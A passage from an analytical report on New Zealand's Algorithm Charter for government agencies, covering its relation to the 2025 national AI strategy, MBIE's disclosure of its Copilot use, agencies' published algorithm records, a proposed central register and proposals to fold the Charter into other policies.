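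There is a better case for keeping the Charter and the guidance separate than the one officials have made. Named chief executives signed the Charter as a promise, while the guidance is advice that the Chief Digital Officer can revise as the technology changes. Moving the Charter into the guidance would reduce its commitments to advice, and adding tips on chatbots to the Charter would quickly date it. Agencies that never signed the Charter need advice too. The Charter also covers systems that AI guidance can miss, as Bocacao and colleagues point out. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which miscalculated welfare debts, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials treated risk scores from hand-written rules as evidence of fraud.

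They also accept that specialist bodies can usefully write specialist rules, and the single manual they propose would still treat different techniques and uses separately, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. Several documents can work if each makes clear when the others apply. The 2025 texts don't do this, and a signatory can read the Framework and the guidance in full without learning that its Charter promises already cover generative AI.

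## The national AI strategy and agencies' record of applying the Charter

The government published New Zealand's first national AI strategy on 8 July 2025, five months after the Responsible AI Guidance. The strategy is written for businesses rather than agencies, and it mentions the Charter only in a note on the copyright page. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which has signed the Charter, used AI to help write the strategy, so the note is an example of how a signatory discloses its own use of generative AI.

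### A strategy for businesses

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concentrates on getting firms to use AI that others have built, since developing large models takes enormous capital. New Zealand was the last OECD country to publish such a strategy. In a 2024 survey, 68% of its small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to invest in AI. MBIE thinks one reason is that firms are unsure what rules will apply. To reduce that uncertainty, it plans to keep the approach Cabinet chose in June 2024, relying on existing law and the OECD AI Principles, and to update particular laws if new risks appear.

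Business leaders welcomed the strategy, but Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, told RNZ in *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) that it was "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues. In *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025), Lensen also objected that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi. Karaitiana Taiuru had called the Charter tokenistic towards Māori, but argued in Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released* that the strategy documents' many references to Māori data, customs and businesses amount to fair consideration. Taiuru chairs the Māori group of the AI Forum, an industry body, and the group had given MBIE feedback on the strategy.

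The Public Service AI Framework predates the strategy and is not subordinate to it. Shane Reti, the minister responsible, wrote in the foreword that the strategy "complements" Judith Collins's work on AI in the public sector. According to dns.govt.nz's *New Zealand's AI strategy and guidance for business*, it "sits alongside" the work led by the Government Chief Digital Officer. The strategy's final text does not name the Framework, so it gives agencies no new instruction about either the Framework or the Charter.

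Earlier drafts of the strategy gave the Charter a larger role. In April 2025, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* was organised around the OECD's policy principles and had a section on the public service. It recommended the algorithm impact assessment toolkit, which it said was originally meant to help government agencies implement the Charter but could also be used by businesses. MBIE kept this passage in its May draft. By July, it had reorganised the document around barriers to business uptake and dropped the whole list of toolkits, including one from the AI Forum. This removed the only passage that gave readers a practical use for the Charter, though it looks more like a change of focus than a judgement on the Charter.

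Businesses got a separate voluntary guide on the same day. The landing page of MBIE's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence guidance for businesses* does not name the Charter, which is unsurprising because only government agencies sign it. Businesses can still find the Charter through the AI Forum, whose governance website complements MBIE's guide. The Forum's *Empowering Organisations for Inclusive & Responsible AI Adoption in Aotearoa New Zealand* lists it among the frameworks that organisations can align with.

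### The disclosure note

MBIE described its use of AI differently in different parts of the strategy. The narrowest account, a note on the copyright page, mentions only "some aspects of content ideation", with human oversight and in line with the Responsible AI Guidance, and adds that MBIE is a signatory of the Charter. According to a case study on page 13, MBIE officials used AI to review literature, survey findings and international practice, and then to generate ideas and improve readability during drafting. The note leaves out the review and the readability edits.

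Lensen asked MBIE for a clearer account under the Official Information Act. MBIE (2025) replied in September that the staff involved got licences for Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant, around May. This was late in the process, as most of the drafting ran from February to June. MBIE encouraged staff to use Copilot to compare documents, generate ideas and images, summarise content, rewrite passages and clarify citations. Their actual use may have differed, and the reply does not link any passage of the strategy to Copilot.

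Lensen then asked whether MBIE had used AI to summarise the consultation feedback. In October, MBIE (2025) confirmed that it had, said that officials had checked the results against the raw feedback, and released the chat histories. The summary is dated 19 August, six weeks after the strategy came out. MBIE therefore probably used Copilot to answer Lensen's first request rather than to write the strategy.

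Ali Knott, a professor of AI at the same university, says in the seminar slides *NZ's AI Strategy* that the note's transparency "adheres to" the Charter, whose relevant commitment is to explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions. Knott criticises the human oversight that MBIE promised. The strategy cites a US Congressional Research Service report for the claim that businesses invest more in AI when they trust government settings to stay stable, but Knott could not find the claim in the report. The strategy also cites a Brookings study for the claim that countries with clear AI strategies outperform others. Knott points out that the study counted New Zealand as already having a strategy, and ranked it high for AI readiness while putting Canada near the bottom.

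The second error is embarrassing because Reti's foreword says that New Zealand had no published strategy until then. Knott's examples show that the checking was not thorough, but they don't prove that AI was to blame. The Congressional report is dated 4 June 2025, so officials added that citation after they had Copilot, though people also misread sources without AI.

The Charter probably did not cover this work. Signatories promise to explain how algorithms inform decisions, and to concentrate on uses that could do serious harm. MBIE's web page on its use of algorithms, last updated in November 2023, defines an algorithm as an automatic process that identifies patterns in data to assess criteria or predict outcomes. MBIE promises there to apply the Charter where an algorithm could significantly affect people's wellbeing, or where many people are likely to suffer an unintended harm, and using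 Copilot to make a paragraph more readable meets neither condition.

The research is harder to judge. Stats NZ's toolkit covers policy decisions as well as operational ones, and a faulty AI summary of other countries' laws could mislead officials about a policy for the whole economy. But the strategy's main decision, to rely on existing law instead of an AI Act, was made almost a year before the Copilot licences arrived, so AI had little chance to inform it.

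So the transparency commitment probably did not apply to most of what MBIE did, and the note was good practice rather than compliance. If the commitment did apply, Knott was too generous, because the note discloses that MBIE used AI but not how the output influenced anything, which signatories to the Charter commit to explaining. MBIE claimed to have followed the Responsible AI Guidance, not the Charter, and mentioned separately that it had signed the Charter. The fuller account came out because Lensen requested it under a law that obliges agencies to answer.

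### What signatories have published

The broadest recent evidence on signatories comes from the March 2026 white paper by Bocacao, Knott and Lensen. In December 2025, they searched each signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found an organisation-wide stocktake of algorithms from only one agency, the Ministry of Justice. They found no algorithm impact assessments, two years after the toolkit for them came out.

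These critics are not independent of one another, and the white paper praises Bocacao's employer, the government agency ACC, as a leader in careful AI adoption. However, anyone can repeat the search to check the result.

A search like this can find only what agencies have published, so it cannot establish whether they complied with the Charter. It would miss a page that refers only to "AI", "models" or "automated decisions", a document that an agency released on request but never put on its own site, and an assessment that an agency completed and kept in its files. A missing stocktake is also not a breach of the Charter. Under the transparency commitment, signatories "may" publish plain-English documentation, and nothing in the text requires a complete list.

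Such a search would leave out MBIE, for example. Its web page gives a few examples of algorithms, including a system that screens passengers before they travel to New Zealand, but it is not a full inventory and would not count as a stocktake. MBIE also has a data science review board with some members from outside the ministry. Under an internal policy that applies the Charter, MBIE "must" document each algorithm's scope, use, information and rules, together with an impact assessment. Stats NZ's toolkit is less firm, saying only that teams "should" complete the process. MBIE's policy also calls for publishing information about algorithms used in decision making.

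Several other signatories have publicly available policies on AI or automated decisions. The Ministry of Social Development has had a standard for automated decisions since 2022. Land Information New Zealand tells staff to disclose AI use in work they release externally. New Zealand Police prohibits generative AI without human involvement and requires audit logs, which is stricter than the Charter. ACC's 2023 policy rules out generative AI for client care and decisions about resources. ACC released that policy in response to a request about the Charter, so the agency evidently saw the two as connected. These policies show that signatories have put real work into governing AI, but not whether staff follow the rules or whether an agency would have written them without the Charter.

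The government also surveyed agencies about AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 survey collected examples of AI use across agencies, and MBIE's strategy describes the 2025 survey as an input to the public service's work programme on AI. Bocacao and colleagues reasonably infer that an agency that answered the 2024 survey and the earlier stocktake for the 2018 *Algorithm Assessment Report* should already have much of the information needed for a public list. But a list of AI uses doesn't show how agencies applied the Charter. An agency could accurately report a chatbot without having rated its risk, and a survey of AI could miss the simpler algorithms that the Charter also covers.

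More recent evidence comes mostly from information requests. In January 2026, the Social Investment Agency's *AI use at SIA* (2026) answered a request for a list of its AI systems and any public documentation about them, referring to its annual report for the documentation. The agency is a signatory, still officially listed under its old name, the Social Wellbeing Agency. In June, Whaikaha, the Ministry of Disabled People, answered another request with *Request regarding planned use of AI* (2026), which includes a table of its AI tools showing each one's purpose, stage of development and responsible team. One tool prepares papers for senior leaders, and another checks that documents are accessible. Whaikaha has not signed the Charter. Two replies are too few to compare signatories with other agencies, but they suggest that the Official Information Act currently produces more detail about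 AI than the Charter does.

### The proposed register and the Canadian comparison

According to Bocacao and colleagues, the Government Chief Digital Officer has committed to a central AI register by 2027. Researchers recommended a similar register in 2019, Taylor Fry suggested one in 2021, and Knott and others called for one in June 2024. In *We Should Register And Robustly Evaluate AI Used Across Government Agencies*, published by Scoop, Knott also wanted agencies to evaluate how often each system is right and whether it works as well as a person. Without that information, the public could not use a register to judge how well a system works.

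The white paper proposes a simpler version that could start sooner, on data.govt.nz, where agencies already upload datasets. Each entry would record when, where and why an agency uses an algorithm, and include the agency's answers to the toolkit's threshold assessment. If the algorithm met the threshold, the entry would also give the date of the latest peer review, the reviewer's job title or qualifications, and what the agency did about the findings. An agency with no recent review would have to justify the gap.

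Agencies rate their own risks under the Charter, and outsiders rarely see the ratings. A register would fix this weakness. A researcher or an affected person could at least notice that an agency had answered "no" to a question where "yes" looked more plausible. Bocacao and colleagues also expect agencies that report nothing to look bad beside those that report.

They may be too optimistic about the effort when they argue that agencies should already have the information. Taylor Fry found in 2021 that some agencies struggled to say which of their processes were algorithms. The toolkit has since made the scope clearer, which should help. A bigger concern is that the 2027 register would leave out the hand-written rules that the Charter covers if it includes only AI.

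Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to publish their algorithmic impact assessments on the government's open data portal. The portal runs on the same software as data.govt.nz, so the technology would be easy to copy, but the requirement matters more. New Zealand agencies could have published their assessments at any time since December 2023, and apparently none did. Adding a category to a website would make publication easier without giving agencies much more reason to do it. A Cabinet direction would give them a reason, and there are precedents, since Cabinet already mandates the government's web standards and security requirements.

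### Proposals to change the Charter

Bocacao and colleagues propose eventually ending the Charter as a separate document and moving its values into the Data Protection and Use Policy, which Stats NZ also looks after and covers the respectful use of people's information. Bocacao argues that the two have much in common. The Charter's commitments to Māori and to affected communities overlap with the policy's principle of manaakitanga, which concerns people's dignity and gives more detail on how to engage with them. The Charter's promise of public benefit fits the principle of he tāngata, which focuses on improving people's lives.

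The technical commitments would go into a new AI manual, modelled on the government's information security manual. The manual would require some controls and recommend others. An agency that declined a recommended control would have to document the remaining risk and accept responsibility for it.

The case for a merger rests partly on existing law. Under the Official Information Act, people can already ask for the rules behind decisions that affect them and the reasons for decisions about themselves. The white paper concludes that transparency is largely compulsory with or without the Charter. This is partly true, but the right to reasons works only when someone asks, and people who don't know that an algorithm was involved have little reason to ask about it. The right also doesn't cover general policy decisions that affect everyone alike. Under the Charter, agencies are expected to explain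 themselves without waiting for a request, and a merger would need to keep that expectation.

The merged policy would also need to keep some form of commitment. The Data Protection and Use Policy is also voluntary and, unlike the Charter, has no public signatures. Bocacao wants the merged policy to be enforceable but is less clear about how. One suggestion is to assess agencies on how well they manage data, which would put some pressure on them but give members of the public no remedy.

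In 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation that works under the direction of iwi (tribal) leaders, published a model for governing AI and called for an urgent overhaul of the Charter to match. The model's values include putting iwi data in iwi hands, and its eight areas of action include workforce training and data classification. Stats NZ deliberately left Māori data sovereignty out of the Charter, so to adopt the model the government would have to revisit that decision as well as add detail to the partnership commitment.

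Bocacao and colleagues support using the model throughout Stats NZ's toolkit, not only in the questions about partnership. As an example, they cite a question about where an agency stores its data, which covers the risk of foreign legal jurisdiction but not the interest iwi may have in keeping the data in New Zealand to have more control over it. They also note that the toolkit's acknowledgements include no Māori data experts. Revising the toolkit would be a good place to start, since Stats NZ can change a questionnaire without asking 29 chief executives to sign a new commitment.

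### The Charter in 2026

Stats NZ does not appear to have announced any change to the Charter in 2026, or any review of the toolkit. The Charter's page on data.govt.nz, which gives its last review date as 15 June 2023, still describes Stats NZ as "now commencing work" on the findings of the December 2021 review, although the toolkit that resulted is almost three years old.

The white paper sorts the review's suggestions into seven groups and finds that two, on better risk assessment tools and the community of practice, are complete. The community has published no updates since September 2023. Two more groups, on Māori expertise and technical resources, have progressed mainly through work outside the system leads' agencies. For the other three, on public participation, an oversight body and a register, Bocacao and colleagues found no public evidence of progress by Stats NZ, although the Chief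 Digital Officer's planned register would address part of the register group.

Stats NZ remains active in data ethics more generally. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes a quarterly newsletter, and the July 2026 edition opened with an editorial by Colin Lynch, the Government Chief Data Steward, on listening to the communities behind the data. The same edition covered the responsible use of AI by Pacific statistics offices and how AI models misrepresent disabled people (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2026). The edition did not mention the Charter, although Lynch looks after it.
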